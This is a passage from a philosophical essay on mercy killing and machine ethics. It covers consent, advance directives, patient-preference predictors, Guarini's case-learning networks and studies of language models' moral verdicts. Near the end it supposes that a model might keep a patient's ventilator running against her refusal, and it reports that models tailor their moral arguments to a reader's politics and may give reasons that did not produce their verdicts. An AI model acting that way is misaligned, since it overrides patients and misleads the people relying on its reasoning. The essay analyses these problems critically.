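On this view, a person's rights limit what others may do to him for his own good even more strictly than what they may do to him for the good of other people. Foot thinks a driver may steer a runaway vehicle away from several people and towards one, but nobody may steer it towards a man, against his will, for his own good. A utilitarian will find this strange, since the person who dies benefits only in the second case. Foot would presumably answer that the man had a right to refuse the benefit.

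The right to be left alone does not always include a right to be kept alive. The soldier's comrades may not shoot him, but they may refuse him a drug that would prolong his life until the enemy arrives. Doctors are in a different position, because they have taken on a duty of care, and Foot thinks a patient can demand whatever is part of normal medical practice even if it is bad for her. She also classes switching off a respirator as letting die. Applied to the ventilator case, her principles give these results:

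| The woman | Lethal injection | Withdrawing the ventilator |
|---|---|---|
| Asks to die | Infringes no right, so it depends on whether death would be good for her | The same |
| Cannot state a wish | Forbidden, unless she asked for it beforehand | Sometimes permitted, depending on what her doctors owe her |
| Wants to live | Forbidden | Forbidden if ventilation is part of normal care |

A programmer could write this as two tests, with charity considered only after justice has been satisfied. This order can prolong the suffering of patients who can't speak. Foot describes hospital staff watching wretchedly as a baby slowly dies of starvation and dehydration, and her principles imply that they have no right to end the baby's life with an injection. She admits it may be illogical to say that we infringe a person's right by taking away something that harms them and that they cannot say they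 want. She keeps the rule because a right would be very weak if it held only when its owner spoke up. The only solution she sees is to appoint guardians who could consent for the child, but she was reluctant to support that while people so readily assumed that a handicapped baby's life had no value.

### Keeping alive someone who wants to die

Declining to kill a patient and forcing her to stay alive are different acts. A competent patient may refuse treatment, so if the woman in version 1 tells her doctors to remove the ventilator, a machine that keeps ventilating her overrides her. If she asks for a lethal injection and the machine declines, it withholds something that, on most views, nobody is obliged to give. Forcing a patient to take medication is a milder case of the first kind of override, and psychologists have tested how people judge a robot that does this.

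Mill's principle rules out the forced ventilation. It also counts against a law that stops a willing doctor from giving the injection, at least if nobody else is harmed. Benatar, in *Assisted Suicide, Voluntary Euthanasia, and the Right to Life*, remarks that liberal societies let competent adults live largely as they choose, yet nearly all deny them help in ending their lives.

Mill made an exception for selling oneself into slavery, which he would not allow because the sale would use a person's freedom to abolish it. A paternalist could apply the same reasoning to euthanasia, since death also ends every later choice. But the analogy seems weak, because a slave goes on wanting things that his owner can deny him, while a dead person has no later wishes.

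Velleman's deontological argument from dignity counts against the woman's request, although he doesn't conclude that she must be kept alive. Another argument starts from the right to life. The American Declaration of Independence describes that right as "unalienable". If nobody can give it away, the woman's consent can't make it permissible to kill her. In *Voluntary Euthanasia and the Inalienable Right to Life* (a 1977 lecture, published as a journal article in 1978), Feinberg tries to show that a person can have an inalienable right to life and still be entitled to choose death.

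Much depends on whether the right to life is what Feinberg calls a discretionary right or a mandatory one. His right to travel to Boston is discretionary, because it includes a right to stay at home. A child's right to education is mandatory, because the child also has a duty to attend school and so can exercise the right in only one way. If the right to life is mandatory, it amounts to a duty to go on living. Feinberg finds mandatory rights reasonable enough for children but "offensively demeaning" when imposed on autonomous adults. If the right is discretionary, the woman may choose not to exercise it.

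Feinberg reconciles this with inalienability by distinguishing waiving a right from relinquishing it. A person who waives her right to life releases someone from the duty not to kill her, but she keeps control and can change her mind. If she relinquished the right, she would lose that control for good. He argues that the right can be inalienable in that nobody can relinquish it, even though its owner can waive it. Foot similarly expects a consenting person to say that *this* man may kill her at this time and in this way, not that anyone may do so whenever he likes.

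This means a program has to record whom the patient gave consent to, for which act and when, rather than store a permanent yes-or-no entry in her file. It also has to let her cancel her consent with a word at any moment before the act.

Wolfe (2018) replies that inalienability is the most plausible argument against euthanasia that the Declaration offers. The argument has some force, because someone who lets a neighbour walk across her land today can refuse tomorrow, but the woman can't take back her waiver of the right to life once a doctor has acted on it. Her waiver may therefore look the same as relinquishing the right. Feinberg's distinction still matters until the doctor acts, since a woman who had relinquished her right could not stop the injection by changing her mind.

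*Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* quotes Feinberg's later book *Harm to Self*, where he says that even a rash person's life "belongs to him and to no one else". He therefore rejected hard paternalism, which overrides a person's voluntary choice for her own good, but accepted soft paternalism, which interferes only when the choice isn't really voluntary. Anyone who agrees with him and still wants to keep the woman on the ventilator has to argue that her request isn't really voluntary.

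### When the wish may be mistaken

The most common reason for doubting a request is that the patient may lack decisional capacity, the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a choice. In English law, an unwise decision does not by itself prove incapacity, and the test applies to a particular decision at a particular time. The woman on the ventilator might be able to decide who should visit her but not whether to die, and she might fail the test in the morning but pass it that evening, once drugs have eased her breathlessness. A single capacity score in her file might therefore not apply to a different decision, or to the same decision a few hours later.

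Ethicists disagree about how much capacity a patient needs to make her own decision. Buchanan and Brock, whose cases trained MedEthEx, hold that the standard should rise with the harm the decision would do. Critics object that the same patient could then be competent to accept ventilation but incompetent to refuse it, so doctors could overrule her simply because they thought her choice was bad. A reasonable compromise is to keep the standard fixed but require stronger evidence that she meets it when a mistake would kill her.

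Foot's account suggests another asymmetry, in that a person needs capacity to *waive* her right to life but not to keep it. If the woman in version 3 is so frightened that she can't think, her wish to live may be a poor guide to her interests, but that doesn't permit anyone to kill her. The worst result from the illustrative scores for MedEthEx was advice to talk a frightened woman into choosing death. This happened because the scores applied the same test of autonomy to a wish to live as to a wish to die. A program that tested capacity only before acting on a wish to die would avoid this result.

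Mill thought bystanders may seize a man who is about to step onto an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn him, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. If the bridge is merely risky, they should warn him and let him decide, unless he is a child, delirious, or too agitated or absorbed to think properly. The woman who feels she is suffocating may well be in such a state. Mill's example also suggests relieving her distress as far as possible without making her unconscious, telling her the facts, and asking her again what she wants.

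A patient can be competent to ask for death and still be asking under pressure. Foot mentions patients who want to die because they feel they are a burden, and says that others may refuse to accept the sacrifice. Accepting it would not be euthanasia as she defines it, because they would not be acting for the patient's sake. This seems right when relatives have hinted that the bills are too high. It is less clear when the patient has always put her family first and nobody has pressed her, since her concern for them is as much her own as any of her other values. A test of capacity can't distinguish between these cases. Someone would have to talk to the patient alone, and perhaps ask whether she would still want to die if money were not a problem.

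Despair may also pass. At the utilitarian calculation's illustrative value of −5 a day, making a patient wait three days subtracts 15 units. The delay is worthwhile if there is more than a 0.5% chance that the wish to die will give way to a life worth 3,000 units. The woman on the ventilator would have only 17 days left after the delay. If each were worth +1 once her despair had lifted, the chance of it lifting would have to be above 88% to justify the wait. A utilitarian therefore has a strong case for stopping a physically healthy person in despair, but a weak one for making a dying patient wait.

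Lawmakers have run into the same problem. Oregon's law on assisted dying originally required every patient to wait 15 days between two spoken requests. Since 2020 it has exempted patients who are likely to die within that time, but a patient with 20 days to live would still have to spend 15 of them waiting.

### An old wish against a new one

Sometimes a person has expressed opposite wishes at different times. The standard example is Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom a medical student, Andrew Firlik, described in 1991. She enjoyed her mystery novels, though she skipped around in them at random, and she painted much the same picture every day. Firlik called her one of the happiest people he had known. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagined that Margo, while still competent, had signed a document stating that if she developed Alzheimer's, she refused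 treatment for any other life-threatening illness, or even wanted to be killed. Suppose she now catches pneumonia, which antibiotics would easily cure.

Dworkin argued that respect for Margo's autonomy favours the document. He thought autonomy matters because it lets people shape their lives according to their own character and values, which the older Margo can no longer do. If it mattered only because people know their own interests best, as Mill thought, the younger Margo would have little authority over a condition she had never experienced. Dworkin also distinguished experiential interests, such as enjoying a sandwich, from critical interests, which concern whether one's life as a whole goes well by one's own standards. Margo's pleasures are real, but he held that prolonging her life would be bad for her as well as disrespectful if she had thought that years of dementia would spoil the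 life she had made.

Rebecca Dresser, a professor of law, answered him in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995). She doubted that most people plan their lives as a coherent story, since many live one day at a time. People who sign such documents often know little about what dementia is like, and someone who has it can't reconsider her instructions in light of experience. If the disease has broken most of the psychological links between the two Margos, they may not even be the same person, and one person has no right to sign away another's life. Dresser argued that doctors should give priority to the patient in front of them, who is content and would benefit from the antibiotics.

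Dworkin's argument works better for the antibiotics than for the killing. Foot accepts consent given beforehand only if the patient has shown "no sign of a change of mind", and a patient who lacks capacity can still show such a sign. Under Foot's condition, Margo has withdrawn any permission to kill her if she clearly wants to go on living. Dworkin would reply that she can't withdraw it because she no longer understands the permission she gave.

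In 2016, a Dutch doctor performed euthanasia on a woman with advanced dementia, based on her written directive. The doctor had put a sedative in the woman's coffee, and when she stirred during the procedure, her relatives held her. A court acquitted the doctor of murder in 2019, and in 2020 the Supreme Court confirmed that doctors may act on a written request from a patient who can no longer express her will.

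A program has to be designed to favor one side of this dispute. Following the latest wish that the patient expressed *with capacity* matches Dworkin's view, while following the latest wish of any kind is closer to Dresser's.

### Predicting a wish nobody can state

In version 2, the woman's doctors have no current wish of hers to follow, and probably no earlier one either. According to *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*, a review of the debate, most people never write an advance directive, and existing ones often don't cover the situation that arises.

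The usual standard is then substituted judgement, under which a relative or other surrogate decides as the patient would have decided. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* splits this into a counterfactual question, what the patient would choose now if she had capacity, and a moral claim, that this is the right choice to make for her. If there is too little information to answer the question, the surrogate falls back on the patient's best interests, according to *Introduction to Major Ethical Appeals and to the Ethics Work-Up* (2026), a teaching document from Baylor College of Medicine's Center for Medical Ethics and Health Policy.

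Surrogates asked what a patient would want are wrong in one third to one half of cases, according to *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026). The paper calls surrogates no more reliable than chance, but for a yes-or-no question only an error rate of one half would support that. It also cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their preferences about end-of-life care over time, so even a perfect record of what the woman once wanted could be out of date.

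In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed a statistical model to help surrogates, the Patient Preference Predictor. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes it, researchers would survey large numbers of people about their age, religion, education, health, values and experiences, and ask which treatments they would want in hypothetical situations. For a patient who can't speak, the model would find how people like her answered and estimate the probability that she would want a given treatment.

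Critics objected that this treats the patient as a typical member of her groups. In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor* (2024), Earp and colleagues responded by proposing to take a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text, and train it further on material by or about her, such as emails, health records, interviews and perhaps social media posts. The result would be a kind of "digital psychological twin". In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues say they are still working on a prototype and have not formally tested one.

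*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), by Georg Starke, Ralf Jox and others, tested three simpler models using data on 1,811 people in Switzerland. Each model predicted whether a person would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. The first used only demographic data, the second added the sort of information found in health records, and the third added more detailed information about the person's preferences. All three did better than the participants' own partners, and the best accuracy was 70.6%. That figure is hard to judge without knowing how many participants gave the more common answer, since a program that always predicted that answer would be right for all of them.

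Cheng, in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, obtained a similar figure, 70.5%, with GPT-4, a language model from 2023. In one of the experiments, accuracy rose from 53% with five sample answers from a patient to 64% with ten, then levelled off. Gonzalez, Reed and Ozdemir, in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Predict Patient's Preferences*, describe a similar test on 50 synthetic patients, derived from real choices between pairs of cancer treatments that differed in survival, health limitations and cost. Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, in *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, point out that the accuracy of about 70% came from data in which people's preferences were much alike. It was still unclear whether a model could predict the choices of individuals who differ from one another, which is the purpose of a personalised predictor.

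| Who or what predicts | The choice | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Human surrogates | Various treatments | About half to two thirds |
| Swiss machine-learning models | Resuscitation | Up to 70.6% |
| GPT-4 | One of two cancer treatments | 70.5% |
| Personalised predictor of Earp and colleagues | – | Not yet tested |

These figures come from different questions and different people, so they don't show that GPT-4 would do better than the woman's brother. None of the tests concerned a lethal injection.

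Nor is it obvious that 70% is good enough. Suppose that ending the life of someone who wanted to live is *w* times as bad as keeping alive someone who wanted to die, and that *q* is the probability that the woman would want the ventilator withdrawn. Withdrawing it is the better bet only if:

q > w / (1 + w)

If the fatal mistake is four times as bad, *q* has to be above 80%. A model that is right 70% of the time on average may have confidence well above 70% for some patients, so it would have to report its confidence in each case along with its answer.

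Errors may also affect some groups more than others. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) notes that Black and Hispanic patients are less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders, partly because of cultural differences and a long history of mistrust. A population-based model would learn that pattern but not the reason for it. It might then predict that a Black woman wants every possible treatment, when people like her in the data were only afraid that doctors would give up on them too soon.

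Earp and colleagues accept that predictions of what a patient would want are very hard to check. The patient can't confirm them, and she dies if doctors withdraw treatment. If she recovers, her illness may have changed what she thinks. Researchers can still compare predictors with surrogates on hypothetical cases, or study people shortly before they lose capacity. Earp and colleagues quote with approval the suggestion "let's build them and find out" from Meier, the lead designer of METHAD.

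### Prediction and consent

More accurate predictions would not answer the objection that a prediction is not consent. Consent is an act by which a person releases others from a duty, while a prediction is a belief about what she would do. A neighbour who takes a woman's car because he correctly predicts that she would have lent it to him has still taken it without permission.

Starke and Jox (2024), who later helped build the Swiss models, argue in *Potentially Perilous Preference Parrots* that even an accurate digital twin would not respect a patient's autonomy. They think a surrogate has to understand the personal reasoning behind the patient's preferences, which takes a shared history with the patient. Earp and colleagues reply that it is useful to know whether a grandfather would want treatment in a coma even if nobody knows why. They add that a language model could point to reasons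 for people to assess. Their example is a 1990 email in which a man named John says he would never want to be kept alive unable to communicate, as a friend's father was after a stroke.

The example also supports the critics, because the email is evidence of her wishes even without a model's prediction. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* states the dilemma in its title. If the patient left clear evidence of her wishes, her family can rely on it directly, and if she didn't, a model trained on her shopping lists and holiday photographs has little relevant information. But a family may never find one relevant email among thirty years of them. A search program that found it would be useful and would leave the interpretation to people who knew her.

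The point about consent applies to human surrogates too. The woman's brother doesn't consent on her behalf merely by guessing what she would say. He may have authority because she or the law appointed him, and he can be asked to explain himself afterwards. A patient could give a predictor some authority in the same way, by agreeing in advance to its use. Earp and colleagues also describe a suggestion by Ballantyne and Style that the program could draft an advance directive while the patient is still competent, for her to correct and approve. She would then make the decision herself, and the prediction would only save her some work.

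It is too late for this in version 2. Foot considered the possibility that, if we could judge confidently what anyone in a patient's condition would want, her right to life might lie "dormant" until she asserted it. In 1977 she thought such confidence was impossible, and an accuracy of 70% hardly changes that. She was more willing to presume that a dying patient would not want machines to keep her alive beyond a certain point, since so many people dread it, but she thought nobody could presume that a patient would want to be killed. On her view, a strong prediction, together with what the woman's brother remembers, might help to justify withdrawing the ventilator but could not justify the injection.

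## Judgement learned from examples, from small networks to language models

MedEthEx and METHAD used duties and concepts chosen by their designers, and training only settled how these combined. A system can also learn to classify killings without being given a moral principle. Its designer provides cases with verdicts, and an algorithm adjusts the system until its verdicts match. The philosopher Marcello Guarini built small networks of this kind in the 2000s. Language models learn from far more text and can also produce arguments for their verdicts, though a good argument is not always evidence of how a model reached its verdict.

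### Guarini's networks

Guarini was responding to a dispute about whether morality needs principles. Jonathan Dancy, the best-known "particularist", holds that moral questions have right answers but that nobody needs rules to find them. When critics asked how anyone could then learn right from wrong, Dancy suggested that artificial neural networks might show how. These networks consist of simple units joined by numerical weights. Training changes the weights according to a rule, without anyone having to supply a rule about killing.

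Guarini's first network learned from 22 short cases. Jack killing Jill was labelled permissible in a case where innocent lives were saved, but not in one where he made a lot of money. Wallach (2007), in *Artificial Moral Agents (AMAs)*, reports that the network was relatively good at classifying 38 further cases. But it could become biased against men or women unless Jack and Jill did exactly the same things in the examples.

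Guarini described a larger version in *Moral Case Classification and the Nonlocality of Reasons* (2013), with 59 training cases and 267 test cases. Its vocabulary covers two people, two acts (killing and allowing to die), six motives and eight consequences. A case enters the network one phrase at a time. At each step, 24 "hidden" units combine the new phrase with a copy of their own previous values, which serves as a working memory:

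Hidden values = f(W × current phrase + U × previous hidden values)

Verdict = g(V × hidden values)

W, U and V are the weights, and f and g are fixed functions. The target is +1 for a permissible act and −1 for an impermissible one. Training worked much better when the network had to output verdicts while it was still receiving a case. Some networks could not learn at all when they had to output a verdict only at the end.

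Relief of extreme suffering is one of the features in the cases. To find out how the network handled it, Guarini treated each case as a point in a space with 24 dimensions, one for each hidden unit, and looked for the direction in which the points varied most. Permissible cases lay towards one end and impermissible cases towards the other, although the network had not been given any information about which cases were similar. Killing and revenge generally moved a case towards the impermissible end, while self-defence and the relief of extreme suffering moved it towards the permissible end.

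He looked most closely at cases modelled on Judith Jarvis Thomson's violinist. In her story, kidnappers connect you to a violinist who needs your kidneys for nine months and will die if you disconnect yourself. Guarini's training set had four examples of letting someone die to escape such a burden, labelled permissible, and four of killing for the same reason, labelled impermissible. The network classified all 33 new cases of each type the same way. It therefore reproduced the distinction between killing and letting die that Rachels attacked, but this is not evidence for the distinction, because Guarini's examples already contained it.

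#### Did the network learn principles?

Guarini also gave the network incomplete cases. It classified "Jack kills Jill" as impermissible, although it had never trained on that case alone. When he replaced the act with a meaningless input and kept the escape from a burden, the network classified the case as permissible. The two features seemed to have opposite effects on the verdict, and killing seemed to have the stronger effect. Yet on one statistical measure of distance, the hidden-unit values for a killing to escape a burden were closer to those of the permissible cases. Guarini's explanation is that escaping the burden outweighs killing in the hidden units, and that the final set of weights reverses this.

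He concluded that *contributory standards* best describe the network. These specify whether a feature counts for or against an act, but not how much. "Killing is wrong" then means that killing always counts against an act, even when something else outweighs it. This resembles Ross's idea of prima facie duties. Guarini argues that a learner needs such regularities. If killing did not usually count in the same direction, the learner would have to store a verdict for every case and would have no basis for judging a new one. In *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* (2010), he had already questioned whether Dancy's view could explain how cases can be more or less similar.

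A particularist can reply that Guarini did the hard part himself by dividing each case into a few labelled features before training. A network that receives "kills" and "extreme suffering is relieved" as separate inputs is likely to treat them as separate considerations. Guarini admits that the network is simple and that the result may not hold for more complex systems.

The division into features also matters for mercy killing, because the network has no input for what the person who dies wants. "Jack kills Jill and extreme suffering is relieved" describes the woman on the ventilator equally well whether she asks to die or wants to live. Guarini illustrates the general problem with rape and slavery, which both violate a person's autonomy. A network whose cases never mention autonomy can't use that similarity unless someone adds the concept and trains the network further. The first network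 also couldn't state a principle or give a reason for its verdicts, and Wallach reports that Guarini thought more developed moral agents would need to do so.

### Language models and patients

A language model has neither limitation, because it accepts a case in ordinary words, including the patient's wishes, and gives reasons when asked. It learns mainly by predicting the next word in its training text, which includes many arguments about euthanasia. Developers then train it further on examples of good answers and on people's preferences between answers. Some researchers have trained models specifically on moral judgements. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) mentions the Delphi project, which used judgements from many ordinary people, as Demaree-Cotton and colleagues had suggested for medical ethics. But most studies test general-purpose models.

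One of these tests involves mercy killing directly. *Evaluating ChatGPT's moral competence in health care-related ethical problems* describes 100 runs of the Moral Competence Test, a standard psychology test, on ChatGPT 3.5 and 4.0 between May and July 2023. The test has two stories. In one, a woman with incurable cancer begs her doctor for enough morphine to kill her, and he gives it to her. In the other, workers break into an office to look for evidence against their managers. The test-taker rates arguments for and against what the doctor and the workers did. The resulting C-index, from 0 to 100, measures how much the ratings depend on an argument's quality rather than the side it supports.

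ChatGPT 4.0 averaged 29.0 and ChatGPT 3.5 averaged 19.3, which the study classes as medium competence. Results varied a lot between runs, with standard deviations of about 11. The scores also combine the two stories, so they don't measure judgement about mercy killing alone. A high score would show that a model recognises respectable arguments on both sides, which is different from deciding whether the doctor acted rightly.

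Treatment refusal is the next closest subject. In *Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics*, Mugu, Carr and colleagues (2025) gave three models and five physicians 44 invented yes-or-no cases about patient autonomy. Seven were about refusing treatment, and euthanasia was not one of the categories. In one case, a 79-year-old man with chest pain refuses all help from an ambulance crew. He is in distress but knows who and where he is, and the question is whether the crew should take him to hospital anyway. His position is close to that of the woman on the ventilator if she asks her doctors to withdraw it.

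The researchers compared each model with the majority view of the physicians. They used Cohen's κ, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A κ of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

| Model | Agreement at first | κ | Agreement after new prompts | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-4o) | 27 of 44 | 0.32 | 39 of 44 | 0.77 |
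| Llama 3.1 70B | 26 of 44 | 0.14 | 40 of 44 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 22 of 44 | 0 | 38 of 44 | 0.73 |

Disagreement among the physicians doesn't explain the poor first results, because the physicians agreed well with one another (κ = 0.77 on a version of the measure for groups). The models also agreed well with one another (0.73), so they seem to have shared many of their apparent errors.

The later results are much less impressive than they look, because Mugu and colleagues kept revising the prompts on the same 44 cases until they could not reduce the number of disagreements further. This shows that people who know which answer they want can often find a prompt that produces it, but not how the models would do on new cases.

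In one of their cases, a teacher brings a nine-year-old girl to hospital with a broken elbow that needs surgery, though not urgently. When asked whether the surgeon could proceed, Gemini answered yes, because surgery was in the girl's best interest. The revised question asked whether the surgeon had "the necessary consent and authority to proceed", and Gemini answered no, because her parents had to consent. Gemini applied the principle of consent only once the question mentioned it. A doctor who asks such a model only whether an injection would relieve the woman's suffering might get an answer that ignores what she wants.

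Results differed on other medical questions. *Disagreements in Medical Ethics Question Answering Between Large Language Models and Physicians* (2024) compared answers from three language models and twelve physicians to difficult ethical questions. The models wrote the 1,248 questions and each answered all of them, while each physician answered about a tenth. Two physicians gave the same answer 55.9% of the time, a physician and a model 57.9%, and two models 76.8%. On these questions, a physician who consulted a model would have met about as much disagreement as one who consulted a colleague. But a physician who consulted three models might have mistaken their agreement for independent confirmation, even though models with similar training tend to give similar answers. The models may also have agreed more often because they wrote the questions.

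All these models are now old, but the results still show why a single figure for agreement with doctors means little unless we know who chose the cases and how much the doctors agreed with each other.

### Reasons before and after the verdict

The most detailed study of the reasons that models give is about moral dilemmas in general. In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025), Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues wrote 640 short cases in which a self-driving car with failed brakes must hit one of two groups of people. The groups differed in size and in the age, gender, social status or fitness of their members. The researchers had models either reason before deciding or decide first and then explain.

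Another language model sorted the stated reasons into 16 types. Half are consequentialist (concerned with outcomes, as utilitarianism is), such as "save the most lives", and half are deontological, such as "treat everyone equally". Subtracting the deontological share of reasons from the consequentialist share gives a score from −1 (all deontological) to +1 (all consequentialist).

| What the groups differed in | Gap, reasons before the verdict | Gap, reasons after the verdict |
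|---|---|---|
| Age | +0.364 | +0.576 |
| Gender | −0.143 | −0.003 |
| Social status | −0.042 | +0.103 |
| Fitness | +0.028 | +0.243 |
| All cases | +0.052 | +0.230 |

Overall, about 53% of the reasons before a verdict were consequentialist, compared with about 62% of those after one. Samway and colleagues say that models tend to favour deontological principles while reasoning and then shift towards consequentialist ones. The averages clearly show the shift, but they don't show an initial preference for deontological principles, because the reasons before a verdict were almost evenly balanced. Deontological reasons were in the majority at that stage only for gender and social status.

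Models also chose to save the larger group more often when they reasoned before deciding, even though their explanations referred less to outcomes. On a scale where 1 means always saving the larger group, they scored 0.79 when they reasoned first and 0.64 when they decided first. This may be partly because a principle of equal treatment can also favour the larger group, since five people count for more than one if each person counts the same. A model's stated theory therefore doesn't reliably predict its verdicts, even in cases as simple as these.

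Training also affected the balance. The study compared six models trained to deliberate at length with similar models that were not. In five of the six pairs, the deliberating model gave more consequentialist reasons. Training on people's preferences between answers had the opposite effect in three of four models.

Very little of this applies to mercy killing, where the person who would die is also the person who would benefit. None of the 16 types of reason mentions consent or a person's own wish to die. "Save the vulnerable" counts as deontological, but for the woman on the ventilator it could support sedating her, protecting her from being killed, or even killing her.

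Larger models come closer to human answers in dilemmas like these. In *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, Takemoto (2026) tested 75 model configurations on the Moral Machine, a set of driverless-car dilemmas that millions of people have answered online. The distance D from human preferences fell with model size S roughly as S to the power of −0.10. At that rate, a model ten times larger would be about a fifth closer to human preferences, and halving the distance would take a model about a thousand times larger. Size explained only half of the variation in distance. Models that reasoned at length also came closer to human preferences, especially if they were small. But closeness to an average is a doubtful goal for euthanasia, for the same reason that averaging the verdicts of ethics committees was.

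### How wording and point of view change the verdict

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, question whether many of these tests measure moral judgement at all. They found that changing the labels of two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could alter models' answers considerably, and that the way earlier studies presented the options had biased their results. They conclude that earlier claims about the moral judgements of language models "cannot be upheld". Their warning applies to any study that makes a model choose between two options, including the driverless-car studies. The evidence concerns moral judgement in general, but models' verdicts on euthanasia could also change with the labels.

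Presentation also affects people's moral judgements. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* (2026) draws on an earlier study that gave a trolley problem to bilingual students. Of these students, 26.9% chose to push a man in front of the trolley, 34% to flip a switch and 39.2% to do nothing. Those who answered in English were more likely to choose the utilitarian options, and those who answered in Persian were more likely to do nothing. ChatGPT-4 and Claude Sonnet both chose to flip the switch. A model whose answer changes with the language would not be unusual by human standards, but a change in its answer is harder to justify when only a label has changed from "1" to "A".

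Models also adjust their moral justifications to match whatever political identity a prompt suggests. Simmons found this in an experiment described in *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of research, and calls it "moral mimicry". With euthanasia, the same model might write about the sanctity of life for a conservative reader and about autonomy for a liberal one. Both essays could be accurate and well argued, but neither would show what the model would recommend for the woman if it had no information about the reader. The review concludes that tests generally find a consequentialist, harm-avoiding profile, but that these results don't imply stable moral beliefs.

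### What developers tell their models to do

A model's answer may also reflect its developer's policy. Under the 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, a model should never encourage or enable self-harm. If a user expresses suicidal thoughts, it should respond supportively, suggest professional help and crisis services, and give no details of methods. On contested moral questions, OpenAI generally wants a fair account of the main views. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, deals more directly with autonomy. If someone wants help with a legal activity that is dangerous only to herself, Claude should weigh her welfare against her autonomy and usually favour autonomy. But it should direct people to emergency services when a life is at risk, whatever the business deploying it has instructed.

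These provisions are difficult to apply to the woman who asks to die. If assisted dying is legal where she lives, her request looks like a lawful choice that endangers nobody else, but it is also a wish to die, which the rules on suicide cover. Suggesting a crisis line is sensible for a healthy person in despair, but it does little for a dying woman who wants to know how to make a lawful request. An answer would probably satisfy both concerns if it explained the law and her options for palliative care, asked about her distress and gave no instructions for ending her life.

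The rules also make experiments harder to interpret. They govern what a model should tell a user, but don't settle whether a doctor who gives a lethal injection acts wrongly. If a model refuses to approve the injection in every version of the case, its training text may have led it to that view, or its developer may have taught it to be careful about suicide. A researcher could partly separate these explanations by asking about a past case in which nobody is at risk.

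### What stable verdicts would show

A persuasive essay on euthanasia is weak evidence of moral reasoning, because a model trained on thousands of essays can write a good one for either side. People still rate models' moral advice highly, and *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* cites research in which they preferred it to advice from professional ethicists. Guarini's network, by contrast, classified all 66 new cases about imposed burdens consistently but could not give a reason for any of them. Arguing well and judging consistently are separate abilities, so researchers have to test them separately.

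The verdict on the woman on the ventilator should stay the same if the researcher reverses the order of the options, translates the case, or tells it from her brother's point of view instead of the doctor's. Other changes should affect the verdict, above all a change from asking to die to wanting to live. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026) tested this second kind of change in ordinary care, by adding statements of what the patient valued to cases based on real clinical notes. It measured whether the recommendations of four families of models changed, and whether they changed in the right direction.

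A model has to pass both kinds of test, because it can be stable and still ignore differences that matter. A model that forbids every lethal injection is perfectly stable. The HERA models were also stable, but they gave the same verdict on the injection whether the woman wanted to die or to live.

The researcher also needs to put each dilemma in many different wordings. *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models* tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two other models on 60 dilemmas, three times each, with a fixed prompt. Repeating a prompt can show whether a model gives the same answer each time, but not whether a new wording would change that answer. Even three new wordings would be too few. If a model departs from its usual verdict at random in one wording out of ten, there is about a 73% chance that it will give its usual verdict in all three.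 With twenty wordings, the chance that it will do so in all of them falls to about 12%.

If a model passes both kinds of test on unpublished cases, where it can't be repeating a verdict from its training text, that would be good evidence that its verdicts depend on the facts that matter, including the woman's wish. Her doctors could then predict what the model would recommend for the next patient. That is a large part of what Moor required of an explicit ethical agent. Passing would not show that the verdicts are right, since a model that allows the injection only at a competent patient's request could be just as stable as one that allows only the withdrawal of treatment.

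It also would not show that the model's stated reasons produced its verdicts. Moor wanted to judge machines by their justifications, but a justification helps with this only if the verdict depends on it. Samway and colleagues found that reasons given before a verdict predicted it better than reasons given afterwards, but they could not establish that the reasons caused it. They also cite earlier evidence that models do not always base their answers on the reasoning they write out. A researcher can test whether a verdict depends on the written reasoning by editing that reasoning. If the model writes that the injection is permissible because the woman asked for it, the researcher can delete that sentence and let the model continue. If the verdict never changes, her request probably wasn't the reason for it.

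Answering questions about a case is also different from acting in one. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* cites several studies in which models' stated moral positions differed from the decisions they later made. A model might consistently answer that doctors must respect the woman's refusal of treatment, yet keep her ventilator running if a hospital gave it control of the machine.

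## Whether a machine can act from compassion

Whether a killing is a mercy killing depends on its motive. A machine's motive matters mainly when the machine itself makes the decision to kill. If a doctor decides out of compassion to end a patient's life and uses a programmed pump to do it, the pump is only a tool, as a syringe would be.

### What compassion does

In a mercy killing, compassion helps the killer notice suffering, supplies her motive, and makes her reluctant to kill and open to doubt. A program could partly serve each of these functions.

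The woman on the ventilator who can't state a wish depends heavily on somebody noticing her distress. DeBaets (2014), in *Can a Robot Pursue the Good?*, argues that moral agents need empathy partly because it lets them recognize that someone else is present, what that person needs and what might harm them. DeBaets thinks a robot could have a working form of empathy if it had sensors for body language, signs of stress and tone of voice, and a simple model of other beings as having their own thoughts and needs.

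Such a robot would rely on outward signs, which can mislead it. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, imagines a programmer who wants a machine not to make people suffer and so tells it not to make them cry. The machine would then refuse to vaccinate children. The programmer could add an exception for vaccines, but unforeseen cases would need exceptions too. In intensive care, a drug that paralysed the woman's muscles would stop her grimacing without relieving her suffocation, and a program that monitored her face would wrongly record an improvement.

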